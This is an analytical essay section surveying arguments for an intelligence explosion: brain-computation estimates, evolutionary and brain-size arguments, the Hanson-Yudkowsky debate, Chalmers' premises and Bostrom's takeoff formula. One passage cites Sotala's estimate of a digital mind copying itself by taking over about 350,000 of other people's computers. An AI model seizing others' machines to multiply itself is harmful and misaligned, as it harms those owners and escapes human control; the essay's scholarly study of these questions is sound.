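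Moravec also says a person doing general-purpose calculation achieves less than one instruction a second. On his figures, a computer with the power of a brain would be at least a hundred trillion times faster than a person at arithmetic before it matched people at anything else. He compares human abilities to a landscape and machine ability to a rising flood. Arithmetic is in the lowlands, chess is in the foothills, and social interaction and hand-eye coordination are on the peaks.

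The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of his estimate, and he expected their successors to pass it within ten years. He did not expect anyone to use them for AI, since nobody would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do. He thought AI would have to wait for cheap computers, and expected machines powerful and cheap enough for humanlike robots in the 2020s.

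### Counting synapses

Bostrom's 1998 paper counts the brain's signals directly:

- about 10^11 neurons
- about 5 × 10^3 synapses for each neuron
- about 10^2 signals a second at each synapse
- about 5 bits in each signal

Bostrom's multiplication gave 2.5 × 10^17, which he rounded to 10^17 operations a second. He counted each bit of signal as one computer operation, which is a convention rather than a measurement. He thought the true value could not be much higher and might be much lower, because many neurons often fire together to make a signal stand out from the noise. He took Moravec's 10^14 as his lower figure.

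To turn these figures into dates, he started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second, and assumed that speed would double every 12 or 18 months. Reaching the lower figure would take about six doublings, and he put that between 2004 and 2008. The upper figure gives 2015 or 2024. Those years match the unrounded 2.5 × 10^17, which would take just over 17 doublings.

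The two estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, but that is only ten doublings, or ten to fifteen years. This made the argument hard to attack, because even if critics showed that an estimate of the brain was wrong by a factor of ten, the date would move by only three to five years. If the doubling continued, almost any finite estimate would give a date within many readers' expected lifetimes.

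Bostrom thought Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, or roughly 2012. His lower date fell safely within that period, but both of his upper dates fell after it.

Some researchers thought that even the upper figure was far too low. Vinge reported that participants disagreed about the brain's computing power at a workshop on building a thinking machine, held by the company Thinking Machines in August 1992. Most agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought that the largest computers were already within three orders of magnitude of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons were far more capable than people generally believed, and that computers might be as much as ten orders of magnitude short.

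Moravec puts the supercomputers of 1990 at about a billion calculations a second. If the brain were ten orders of magnitude more powerful, it would perform around 10^19 calculations a second, a hundred times Bostrom's upper figure. At Bostrom's doubling times, closing the gap would take 33 to 50 years from 1992. Vinge thought that if machines were still too weak to take over hardware design, progress might level off in the early 2000s and never match the brain's computing power.

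### Past the lower estimate

Ray Kurzweil brought these calculations to a much larger audience in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He settled on an estimate of 10^16 operations a second for reproducing the brain's functions, and expected supercomputers to reach it by about 2010 and thousand-dollar computers by about 2020. He had already predicted in an essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, that the twenty-first century would bring about twenty thousand years of progress at the then-current rate.

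Kurzweil's best-known date is 2045. *The Singularity Is Far*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, summarises Kurzweil's book as predicting that by then, advances in AI, neuroscience and nanotechnology would let people transcend biology and upload their brains to computers. As his title indicates, Aaronson thought this was further off, but he praised Kurzweil for not basing his conclusions on speculation about quantum computing or faster-than-light travel.

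| Basis of the estimate | Operations a second | When hardware would match it |
|---|---|---|
| Vision and neuron counts (1976) | about 10^12 | 1986, for a million dollars |
| Retina, scaled up by volume (1998) | 10^14 | 2004 to 2008 for supercomputers, the 2020s for cheap machines |
| Synapse count (1998) | 10^17 | 2015 to 2024 for supercomputers |
| Kurzweil's figure (2005) | 10^16 | about 2010 for supercomputers, about 2020 for cheap machines |

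Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold between 1976 and 1998, and later estimates span an even wider range. Every date in the table is based on the assumption that computers would keep improving after they matched the brain, since reaching 10^14 or 10^17 would not itself make chip designers stop.

Bostrom connected brain-equivalent hardware to superintelligence by supposing that somebody has a human-level AI and never improves its software. If the hardware doubles in speed after 18 months, the AI thinks twice as fast, and a few more doublings produce what he called weak superintelligence. This holds even if the extra power comes from adding processors, as long as the program can share its work among them. A machine that simulates a hundred billion neurons on a hundred thousand processors has a million neurons on each, which leaves plenty of work to share among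 more processors. With enough processors, though, each would spend most of its time waiting for signals from the others. The argument also leads only to a faster human-level mind, a limit Vinge illustrated by asking whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would ever arrive at human insight.

Bostrom added postscripts as the predicted dates arrived. In October 2005 he recorded that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second, passing Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. He added that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. McCarthy's 1976 doubt had held up well so far, since a computer could pass an estimate of the brain's power without anyone knowing how to make it think.

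This left uncertain how much computing power was needed, but it did not refute Bostrom or Moravec. Bostrom had allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get machines of that size, and Moravec had never expected anyone to devote a supercomputer to the problem. A new project called Blue Brain was about to simulate 10,000 neurons in great detail, and Bostrom calculated that simulating a whole brain at that level of detail would take about 2 × 10^19 operations a second. Even that looks low, because scaling the project's computer up to 10^11 neurons, Bostrom's own count, gives about 2 × 10^20.

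In March 2008 he added that he had made "the case for" superintelligence by 2033 without meaning to deny that someone could make a case against it. He put the probability of superintelligence by that date at less than 50%.

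## Evolution and brain size as arguments, 2001 to 2018

The hardware arguments could show, at best, that machines would think faster than people, not better. In the early 2000s, Yudkowsky began looking to biology for the missing evidence. Knowing how human intelligence evolved could help people judge whether evolution was likely to have stopped near the maximum.

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, argued that human intelligence is far from the maximum. Natural selection has no foresight, so it cannot build part of a reasoning mind in preparation for the rest. Our ancestors evolved vision, memory and the other components because each was useful for other reasons, and general intelligence appeared only when they happened to have every component it needed. Yudkowsky put the age of modern humans at 50,000 to 100,000 years. He thought this was long enough for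 selection to adjust the size or strength of existing traits, but too short to build complex new ones. So any improvement useful only to a species that can already reason had hardly had a chance to evolve.

### The first species to get there

In the best-known version of the idea, Bostrom wrote that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He argued that we filled that niche because we got there first, not because we are especially well adapted to it. One quotation site credits the line to Bostrom's *Science AMA series* (2014), a question-and-answer session on Reddit, while Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes* credits it to his book of the same year.

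A 2018 blog post, Technically Exists' *How intelligent are we?*, sets out the reasoning at more length. This first-to-civilisation argument has five steps:

1. Intelligence in our ancestors rose gradually, over millions of years.
2. Above some level of intelligence, a species can build a technological civilisation.
3. A species that reaches that level builds one quickly, before evolution has time to change its brain much.
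4. A species living in a young civilisation is therefore only slightly above the minimum.
5. The minimum for starting a civilisation is unlikely to be the maximum that physics allows, so there is probably room above.

By the post's estimates, chimpanzee-like brains took about 5 million years to become human ones, and farming began about 12,000 years ago. If brains grew fourfold over those 5 million years at a steady percentage rate, another 12,000 years would add about 0.3% to their size.

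Genes also spread slowly. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) calculates that a gene giving its carriers a 3% advantage takes 875 generations to spread through a population of half a million. At 25 years a generation, that is almost 22,000 years, nearly twice as long as farming has existed. He mentions a claim that human genetic change has sped up a hundredfold since farming began, but suspects that much of this change involved traits such as the ability to digest milk and wheat.

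So evolution probably has not changed our brains much since civilisation began. But the third step also includes the claim that civilisation begins soon after a species becomes capable of it, and the evidence for this is much weaker. The blogger reasons that if a lower level of intelligence had been enough, civilisation would have arisen earlier, at that level. This is true only if species develop civilisation soon after becoming capable of it, which is the claim in question.

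By Yudkowsky's dates, people with modern brains lived for roughly 40,000 to 90,000 years before anyone farmed. This delay does little to weaken the argument, because at the same steady rate, brains would grow by only about 3% even in 100,000 years.

A much longer delay would matter more. If *Homo erectus*, an ancestor that Yudkowsky places 1.8 million years before us, was already clever enough for civilisation but lacked a steady enough climate or a dense enough population, our brains could be about 65% larger than the minimum. *Homo erectus* may well have been incapable of farming, but we cannot infer this from the date when farming began, and we have no second species to compare ourselves with.

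The last step is also less secure than it looks. The first climbers to reach the top of Everest were probably not far above the minimum ability needed, but there is nowhere higher to climb. Other evidence about what minds can do is needed to show whether there is room above the minimum for civilisation, and how much. The argument works better as a reply to the view that humans are near the top because we are the cleverest species around, since any species that was first to build a civilisation could say the same.

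### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky also tried to show how far above human intelligence the maximum might be. In *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences, he describes two diagrams from his lectures. The first shows intelligence as people usually think of it, with a "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. The second adds a mouse and a chimpanzee. It places all four near the left, with the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side, and the line extends far to the right.

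When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the second diagram at a conference in 2006, he said that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky was speechless, but Hofstadter may have been right, depending on what the line measures.

Yudkowsky's answer is to compare brain designs. Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts, perhaps with a few genetic tweaks, while a chimpanzee's brain differs much more from both. A reader of the blog Overcoming Bias pointed out that a mouse also has a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so by this measure the mouse is close to Einstein too. The reader thought this strengthened the point. But if a mouse and Einstein are close in brain design, we can infer very little about closeness in ability from closeness in design.

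In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky says that humans and chimpanzees share the vast majority of their neural architecture, and compares human intelligence to icing on a chimpanzee cake. If such a small difference in architecture lets humans do algebra when chimpanzees cannot, a few tweaks might also account for a large gap in ability between ordinary people and Einstein.

Measuring ability directly gives different answers for different tasks. The village idiot and the chimpanzee both score zero at discovering general relativity, so Hofstadter's placement is right by that measure. But the two humans are equally good at buying a train ticket, which the chimpanzee can't do. Another reader of Overcoming Bias rejected the idea that intelligence is a single quantity.

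Design distance is a reasonable guess about how hard each stage would be to build. If engineers worked along the line at a steady pace, they would spend a very long time below the village idiot and then pass Einstein almost at once. Yudkowsky uses the scale this way in 2013, arguing that AI was moving steadily through the stretch below the idiot and only appeared to be stuck because people were watching the short stretch between the idiot and Einstein. This claim about how AI would cross the human range is worth testing. But it assumes that AI developers face the same order of difficulty as evolution did, and computers were already far better than any human at arithmetic when they were still worse than a mouse at seeing.

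Yudkowsky gives less evidence for the right-hand end of the line. He fills it with planet-sized "Jupiter Brains" and with Deep Thought, a computer in Douglas Adams's comic novels that deduces the existence of rice pudding and income tax before anyone can switch it off. He admits that reasoning from fiction is a fallacy. His better evidence is that people are bad at many kinds of thinking. Most of us cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in our heads, even though the brain has trillions of synapses. He thinks our brains evolved for hunting deer and arguing over the meat, and he finds it amazing that anyone has managed to do physics with them.

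This shows that the brain is badly suited to some tasks, and that there is clearly room to exceed human performance on them. It does not show that there is as much room in physics as in mental arithmetic, because a simple machine can multiply by following a known method, and nobody has such a method for discovering relativity.

### Larger brains

Writers who used biology also argued from brain size. In 2002 Yudkowsky reported that our ancestors' brains had tripled relative to body size in 5 million years, and that the prefrontal cortex, a frontal area involved in planning, had grown sixfold by a similar measure. He noted that Moore's law, at one doubling every 18 months, would produce a sixfold increase in 3.9 years. In 2013 he wrote more simply that human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains.

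*Plenty of Room Above Us* gives the usual explanation for why brains didn't keep growing if a threefold or fourfold increase did so much: a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) explains that walking upright limits the canal's width. Babies could be born with smaller heads and grow more afterwards, but a longer childhood was very risky for our ancestors. Food was another limit, because a newborn's brain takes about 60% of the energy its body uses, and that energy must come from its mother.

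Neither limit applies to a computer, so if these limits stopped the brain from growing, machines could continue past that point. Yudkowsky adds that even if a triple-sized head would make a person superintelligent, we should not expect to see such people, because they and their mothers would not survive the birth.

Yudkowsky also noted evidence against the idea that childbirth was the main limit on brain size. Some people with unusually large heads were born safely, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours. If larger brains had been strongly useful and childbirth had been the main limit, most heads should be about as large as the birth canal allows. He concluded that there has been no strong selection for larger brains in recent evolutionary history.

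Human brain growth seems to have slowed or stopped before civilisation began, and not only because of limits on head size. This is some evidence against the view that civilisation interrupted a continuing rise in human intelligence. Brain organisation could have kept improving without any change in size, but skulls preserve little evidence of that.

Adding brain tissue is also different from adding people. Yudkowsky wrote in 2002 that six humans have a fair advantage over one human, but one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees. He later cited a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and "the World", in which about 5,000 people voted on a typical move, advised by several strong players. The team played far better than its members could have alone, but Kasparov still won, with perhaps a ten-thousandth as many synapses. Most of the voters were not masters, so the synapse count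 exaggerates the strength of the opposition. Still, the example gives some reason to think one large mind could do things that many small ones could not.

In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), the computer scientist Shane Legg studied mathematically how complex a program must be to learn to predict sequences of ones and zeros. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it. Legg proved that any program able to learn every computable sequence up to complexity *n* must itself have a complexity of at least about *n*, and that some program can do it with only slightly more. So a more powerful predictor is always possible, but more powerful predictors have to be more complex.

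This only loosely fits the idea that a limited brain means limited intelligence, because Legg measures the length of a program, not the number of neurons that run it, and his theorem ignores how long the program takes. He also proved that, above a certain complexity, nobody can use a given formal system to prove that a particular program is one of these powerful predictors. He concluded that their development would have to become mainly experimental.

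### When thinking pays for more thinking

Even if larger or better brains are possible, machines may not reach that level of intelligence quickly. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky reduces the problem to one quantity, the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much further improvement an AI can find after using its intelligence to improve itself.

He introduces the idea with a nuclear reactor. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. If *k* is a half, 1,000 neutrons lead to 500, then 250, and the reaction dies out. If *k* is one, the reaction continues at the same level, and if *k* is two, it grows about a thousandfold in ten rounds.

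How long each round takes also matters. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late, by decaying fission products. Without them, *k* would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have faded. The reactor ran for 28 minutes, enough for 14 doublings, or a 16,000-fold increase. If the immediate, or "prompt", neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, 14 doublings would have taken less than a second and a half.

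Yudkowsky describes three possible futures for AI in these terms:

- With *k* below one, there is an "intelligence fizzle". Perhaps each tenfold increase in effort adds only the same small amount of ability, so self-improvement soon peters out.
- With *k* slightly above one, there is "intelligence combustion". AIs speed up economic growth, but the improvements come from the whole world economy and no single system races ahead.
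- With a prompt *k* far above one, there is an intelligence explosion. An AI improves itself by rewriting its software or obtaining more existing computers, without having to wait for anyone to build a new chip factory.

Factories correspond to the late neutrons because they slow the takeoff even if *k* is high. Yudkowsky says he does not intend the reactor as an argument by analogy, and he points out that Fermi understood uranium well enough to calculate *k*, whereas nobody could do this for minds. *k* would also change as intelligence increased. If intelligence has any ceiling, *k* must fall below one before intelligence reaches it, and an explosion can produce intelligence far beyond ours only if *k* stays above one until well past the human level.

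Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion, and much of his evidence came from evolution. He first argued that if every modest gain in intelligence needed ten times as much hardware, humans would have needed enormous brains to become smarter than their early ancestors. In his view, a fourfold increase in brain size was enough because the brain's algorithms, its methods of processing information, were also improving.

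He also infers that better algorithms made larger brains more worthwhile. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If extra thinking were of little use, selection would favour a smaller brain and the saved energy would go elsewhere in the body. Instead our ancestors' brains grew, just as people may spend more on lighting when efficient bulbs make light cheaper. This is a good argument, but more food could also explain the growth, because it would have helped our ancestors support larger brains even if their brains' algorithms had not improved.

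Yudkowsky takes his evidence on timing from the fossil record. The change from *Australopithecus*, an early ancestor with a small brain, to *Homo erectus* took 3.2 million years, and the change from *Homo erectus* to us 1.8 million. If intelligence became steadily harder to improve, the second stage should have taken longer, unless it brought less improvement. Yudkowsky admits that he can compare the amounts of improvement only roughly, from things like tools, campfires and throat shapes.

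Selection for intelligence may also have become stronger in the second stage, as our ancestors came to rely more on their wits. If so, the shorter time does not show that the improvements were equally easy. Yudkowsky replies that stronger selection could make up for diminishing returns only to a limited extent. A new gene with a 3% advantage has about a 6% chance of spreading through the population. If its advantage falls to 0.3%, the chance falls to 0.6% and the gene takes ten times as long to spread. So if each improvement had brought much less benefit than the one before, evolution would almost have stopped.

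This is the best part of his case, but it concerns benefits measured in surviving children. If people strongly preferred the cleverest mates, a tiny gain in intelligence could lead to many more children, and genes for intelligence would keep spreading even as the improvements in thinking shrank. Yudkowsky accepts this possibility. An AI working on a hard scientific problem gets no such advantage from being slightly cleverer than others.

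He also has to connect evolution's difficulties with those of human engineers. He argues that engineering should generally be easier, because people can plan ahead. Freely rotating wheels, for example, are efficient, but evolution has hardly ever produced them because half a wheel is useless. This gives some reason to expect engineers to avoid evolution's obstacles, but they may still meet obstacles of their own.

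### Reading the odds from one success

All of this evidence comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. Observers exist only on such planets, so every observer would find that intelligence had evolved on their planet even if this was extremely improbable. Carl Shulman and Bostrom analysed this selection effect in a 2012 paper, which Yudkowsky summarises.

He illustrates this with a crowd of lockpickers who each have five hours to open five locks. Some of the locks take ten hours on average and others a hundred, so very few people finish. Among those who do, the hundred-hour locks will have taken about as long as the ten-hour ones. The harder locks eliminate far more people, but anyone who finishes must have opened them quickly to stay within the five hours.

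If evolution had to get through several such locks, we should expect them to be spread fairly evenly over the history of life, however hard each one was. The origin of complex cells and the origin of many-celled animals could each have been a hard step, since each took around a billion years. The few million years between *Australopithecus* and humans are too short to contain a hard step. The 50 million years or so from mouse-like ancestors to humans are probably also too short, though Yudkowsky does not rule out a hard step in that period.

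Selection effects therefore do little to weaken the argument about human evolution. They could hide a great difficulty in evolving a mouse, but are unlikely to hide one between a mouse and a human. This result depends on disputed rules for reasoning about one's own existence, and Yudkowsky had little confidence in the practical advice he could draw from it. It also doesn't cover difficulties above the human level, where evolution on Earth has left no record.

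### Was it the brain or the culture?

Better brains may explain only part of why humans have landed on the Moon and chimpanzees have not. There are also many more humans, and they can tell one another what they know. Even with the same brain, Einstein would not have developed his physics if he had grown up without language or teachers.

Yudkowsky treats the gap between chimpanzees and humans as a sign of how much a modest improvement in a brain can achieve. But if most of that gap comes from accumulated culture, an AI with a better brain than ours might have a much smaller advantage over us than we have over chimpanzees.

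Robin Hanson emphasised accumulated content over individual brilliance in a blog debate with Yudkowsky in late 2008, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). One of his examples was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to make better tools for making tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team had publicly demonstrated a computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson argued that if a few brilliant ideas could set off rapid self-improvement, this team should have raced ahead of everyone else. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually build up in a large community of makers and users.

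Yudkowsky answered that the important factor was how quickly a team's results improved its own ability. Engelbart's tools helped his team work but did not improve its members' brains. A self-improving AI would differ in this respect, but it would still need the thousands of small insights, and even a clever AI might have to find them one by one or learn them from the people who already had them.

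Yudkowsky had noted in 2002 that human knowledge grew enormously while brains stayed essentially constant, a fact both sides could use. For Hanson's side, it shows how much culture can do without better brains. For Yudkowsky, it shows only what happens when those who add to knowledge cannot also improve themselves, whereas an AI might be able to do both. Bostrom (2009), in the short essay *Superintelligence*, took a similar view and called human brain power arguably the chief limit on the rate at which civilisation develops, which could be true even if culture explains how far humans have come.

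In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky discusses the cultural objection at length as a question of one-time gains. The objection is that a species can learn to pass on its knowledge only once, so if that step explains most of our lead over chimpanzees, an AI cannot repeat it for the same benefit. Yudkowsky replies that humans may have gone only a little way past the threshold for passing on knowledge. We share it slowly, through speech and writing, whereas AIs might copy whole skills directly, like "thousands of mutually telepathic Einsteins".

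He then raises a fair objection to his own reply, that going from no sharing to a little might matter far more than going from a little to a lot. Against this, he mentions the printing press, which came long after speech and writing but seems to have brought larger gains than either. That is suggestive, though many other things changed in the centuries after printing.

A novel by Greg Egan contains a stronger version of the objection, a theorem that any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable. More intelligence would then bring no new kinds of thought. Yudkowsky answers that many people try to learn linear algebra and fail, and some probably never could learn it. With endless time and paper they could simulate a mathematician's brain by hand, but they still would not understand the subject. This reply is convincing about ordinary people, but it is less clear that there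 are subjects nobody could ever understand.

The cultural objection succeeds against one use of the chimpanzee comparison. Nobody can say how much of our lead over chimpanzees is due to individual brains, so we cannot use the size of that lead to estimate how much more a machine with a better brain could achieve. Human intelligence may still be far from the maximum, but achievements such as the Moon landing don't measure how far.

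### Why evolution had not already done it

The central question of Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg's paper on enhancing human beings with drugs and other treatments is why we don't already have more intelligence, if more is possible and useful. They call this the "evolutionary optimality challenge". Anyone who proposes an improvement should be able to say why evolution has not already made it. Bostrom and Sandberg accept three kinds of answer.

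Conditions may have changed since our ancestors' day. A brain that needed more food would have been a serious burden on the African savannah, but many people now have more food than they need, and surgeons can deliver babies by caesarean section. Bostrom and Sandberg compare adapting the brain to new conditions with fitting new tyres to a car for icy roads, which is much easier than designing a car. They warn that this argument does not cover every proposal. Sleeping less looks attractive now that food is plentiful, but sleep has other functions that scientists do not fully understand.

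People may also want things that evolution never favoured, such as scientific discoveries or good government, because natural selection rewards surviving descendants. Bostrom and Sandberg compare people in this position to a poor mechanic who could not design a BMW but could easily turn one into a device for collecting rainwater. Yudkowsky's example, from 2013, is John von Neumann, who had only one child although many of his colleagues thought him the cleverest person they had ever met.

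Finally, evolution could not reach some improvements. In his 2002 paper, Yudkowsky gives the example of the genetic code, which has 64 three-letter "words" but uses them for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so several words mean the same thing. A designer might give a spare word a new meaning. Evolution cannot easily do this, because the change would damage almost every protein unless millions of other changes happened at once. Bostrom and Sandberg urge caution with this kind of answer, since evolution has often achieved with simple materials what engineers still cannot.

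All three answers are easy to give for a machine. It does not need a birth canal, its designers can choose what it is good at, and it can use materials that no animal could grow. So the absence of cleverer animals is poor evidence against cleverer machines. But these answers only remove objections. They do not show that a cleverer machine would work.

The second answer also leads to a different view of how quickly machines would improve. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that evolution did not mainly select chimpanzees or their ancestors for making technology, doing science or building a culture. Because those abilities mattered so little, fairly simple changes that selection had not favored may have been able to improve them greatly. Once our ancestors began to benefit from such changes, their abilities rose very quickly.

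AI developers, in contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage. Christiano therefore expected them to make the easy improvements along the way, instead of leaving many for one system to gain all at once. On his account, the sudden rise of humans is weak evidence about whether AI would rise suddenly. But if evolution barely selected for science, there is also little reason to think it made humans nearly as good at science as anything could be.

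## Academic versions of the argument and their critics, 2010 to 2024

Until 2010, most of this discussion took place on internet forums, in popular books and at independent workshops. Chalmers set out the argument in numbered premises, as philosophers do, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. He also doubted the hardware forecasts, because he thought the history of AI showed that software was the harder problem.

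### Three steps from human level to far beyond it

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for superintelligence. The argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon afterwards.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon afterwards.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon afterwards" means within decades. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops an intelligent system from using its ability to create other intelligent systems. Examples are wars, energy shortages and a decision not to build successors. Chalmers thought that a lack of will, or active prevention, was the most likely kind. He kept the definition narrow so that the argument could fail. If machines tried to improve themselves and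 found nothing to improve, the argument would be wrong, because that outcome doesn't count as a defeater.

Chalmers gives two reasons for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, and people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do it faster. By 2012 he gave the evolutionary reason only a secondary role, partly because of the selection effects that Shulman and Bostrom had analysed.

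The second premise relies on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation isn't either if the only improvement is greater accuracy, because even a perfect simulation is only as intelligent as the person simulated. But people can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm, so if one of these produced AI, a better version should produce AI+. This step requires only that intelligence at least slightly above that of the most intelligent human is possible.

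The third premise requires that intelligence can rise far above the human level. It rests on the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, the thesis implies that it can design a machine 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, the series reaches it in 49 generations. If the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the series never rises more than about 21% above the human level.

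The proportionality thesis therefore includes the claim about headroom. If there were a ceiling 30% above us, the third machine in the series could not exist. Chalmers discusses this possibility in only a few lines. He sees little reason to think that human thought is near the limits set by physics, and says it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to an upper bound. This is a fair reason to doubt that the ceiling is just above us, but it does not show that the ceiling is a hundred times higher.

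His evidence for proportionate gains is also thin. He says that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed, a computer in one case and nothing important in the other. Thorstad makes two objections, both of which seem right. The first is that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The second is that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing such systems, so the example does not connect design ability with intelligence.

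A journal later published 26 commentaries on the paper. Chalmers counted about fifteen as favourable or sympathetic and about seven as wholly sceptical, and was mildly disappointed that none focused on the proportionality thesis. In one commentary, the computer scientist Drew McDermott pointed out that a series of ever smaller improvements can approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument defines each step as an improvement of at least a fixed size. This answers the logical objection, but the thesis still has to establish that machines could keep taking steps of that size.

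A teacher in an audience at Berkeley challenged the argument with a parody. The teacher defined a superteacher as someone we teach to be better at teaching than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. People have been training teachers for thousands of years without one. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that pupils' brains limit what any teacher can achieve. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form alone cannot guarantee an explosion. For Good's argument to work, machine design has to differ from teaching in some way that keeps the gains from shrinking.

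As a fallback, Chalmers argues that even if no design for a mind is much better than ours, a being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses did in five years would be far beyond us. To fit five years into a second, each of those geniuses would have to think roughly 160 million times faster than normal. At Drexler's figure of a million times normal speed, the same thinking would take a little under three minutes, which would still be extraordinary. The project's uranium and plutonium plants, however, would take as long to build as before.

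### Lists of advantages

In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon collected earlier writers' reasons for thinking that machines could surpass human intelligence. Both then worked at the institute Yudkowsky had founded, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They argued that a machine could have more computing resources than a brain, communicate faster internally and take more steps in sequence. People could also copy and edit it, its copies could share goals, and it could reason with fewer errors.

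Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, sorted a similar list into four groups: better hardware, self-improvement, cooperation, and freedom from human handicaps that a machine need not share. Some advantages are small but add up. A mind that thinks 10% faster than ours gains more than an extra month of thinking every year. Others would remove human problems such as fatigue. Someone could copy an uploaded worker while it was rested, delete the worker when it grew tired, and start again from the copy.

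Copying a digital mind costs only the hardware to run it, whereas raising a child in the United States costs more than $200,000 and takes about two decades. Sotala estimates that a digital mind could run 12,000 copies of itself by taking over about 350,000 of other people's computers, the size of the largest botnets, or networks of hijacked machines. The estimate assumes that each computer is a hundred times as powerful as those of 2012 and that the mind needs 10^13 operations a second.

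The advantage of copying is real, but its size is uncertain because it depends heavily on how much computing power the mind needs. Elsewhere in the paper, Sotala cites an estimate that an upload would need between 10^18 and 10^25 operations a second. At the lowest figure, the same botnet could run only about an eighth of one upload.

Most of the other advantages depend on whether anyone can understand and modify the mind. A machine might find large improvements quickly if intelligence has a compact theory behind it, like relativity, but progress could be slow if intelligence is a collection of separate tricks. Sotala calls the extent of the advantages an open question, and says that debates about takeoffs lasting hours or weeks distract from the dangers of one that takes years or decades.

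The lists strengthened the case for headroom because it no longer depended on a single ratio of speeds. A critic who showed that a neuron does more computation than a transistor would still have to answer the points about copying and coordination. But every advantage on the lists assumes a machine that already thinks about as well as a person, and copying that machine adds more minds without making them better.

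### Bostrom's forms of superintelligence

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought most of this together. He distinguished speed, collective and quality superintelligence, and claimed that any one of them could eventually build the other two. In a passage reproduced on the quotation site organism.earth, he says that a simulated brain running 10,000 times faster than a biological one could read a book in seconds and complete a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The arithmetic is about right, since a five-hour afternoon would give it more than five years of thinking. The outside world would seem very slow to such a mind. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom suggested that it could cope partly by being very small or living in a virtual world.

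A collective superintelligence, made of many lesser minds, can improve by adding members or by organising them better. Bostrom uses "quality superintelligence" to mean a mind that can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, however fast they think.

His hardware comparison covers memory as well as the ten-millionfold gap in component speed. By one estimate, an adult brain stores about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, far less than a cheap smartphone. The software advantages he lists are much like those Muehlhauser and Salamon describe: people can edit a program, copy it, give its copies the same goals, let them share memories, and add new modules for tasks that brains handle badly.

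None of this says how quickly a machine would use the room above us. For that, Bostrom proposed a formula:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that people and machines put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. If effort rises while recalcitrance stays low, intelligence grows faster and faster.

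Bostrom's own numerical case begins when the system contributes as much to its improvement as all the people working on it. Call its intelligence at that moment 1. The people's effort stays at 1 and the system's effort equals its intelligence, *I*, so the total effort is 1 + *I*. Bostrom also supposes that recalcitrance is 1/*I*, which means that every doubling takes the same effort however intelligent the system has become. The formula is then:

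d*I*/d*t* = *k* × *I* × (1 + *I*)

He sets *k* so that the people working alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months. With the system's help, Thorstad reports, the first doubling takes 7.5 months, a thousandfold rise takes 17.9 months, and intelligence becomes infinite at 18 months. Physics would prevent infinite intelligence, but a thousandfold rise would be enough for the argument.

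Changing only the assumption about recalcitrance gives very different results, even if all three systems start out improving at the same rate:

| Effort needed for each doubling | Recalcitrance | First doubling | Thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 1/*I* | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| Doubles each time | constant | 10.5 months | 13 years |
| Quadruples each time | *I* | 15 months | about 2,150 years |

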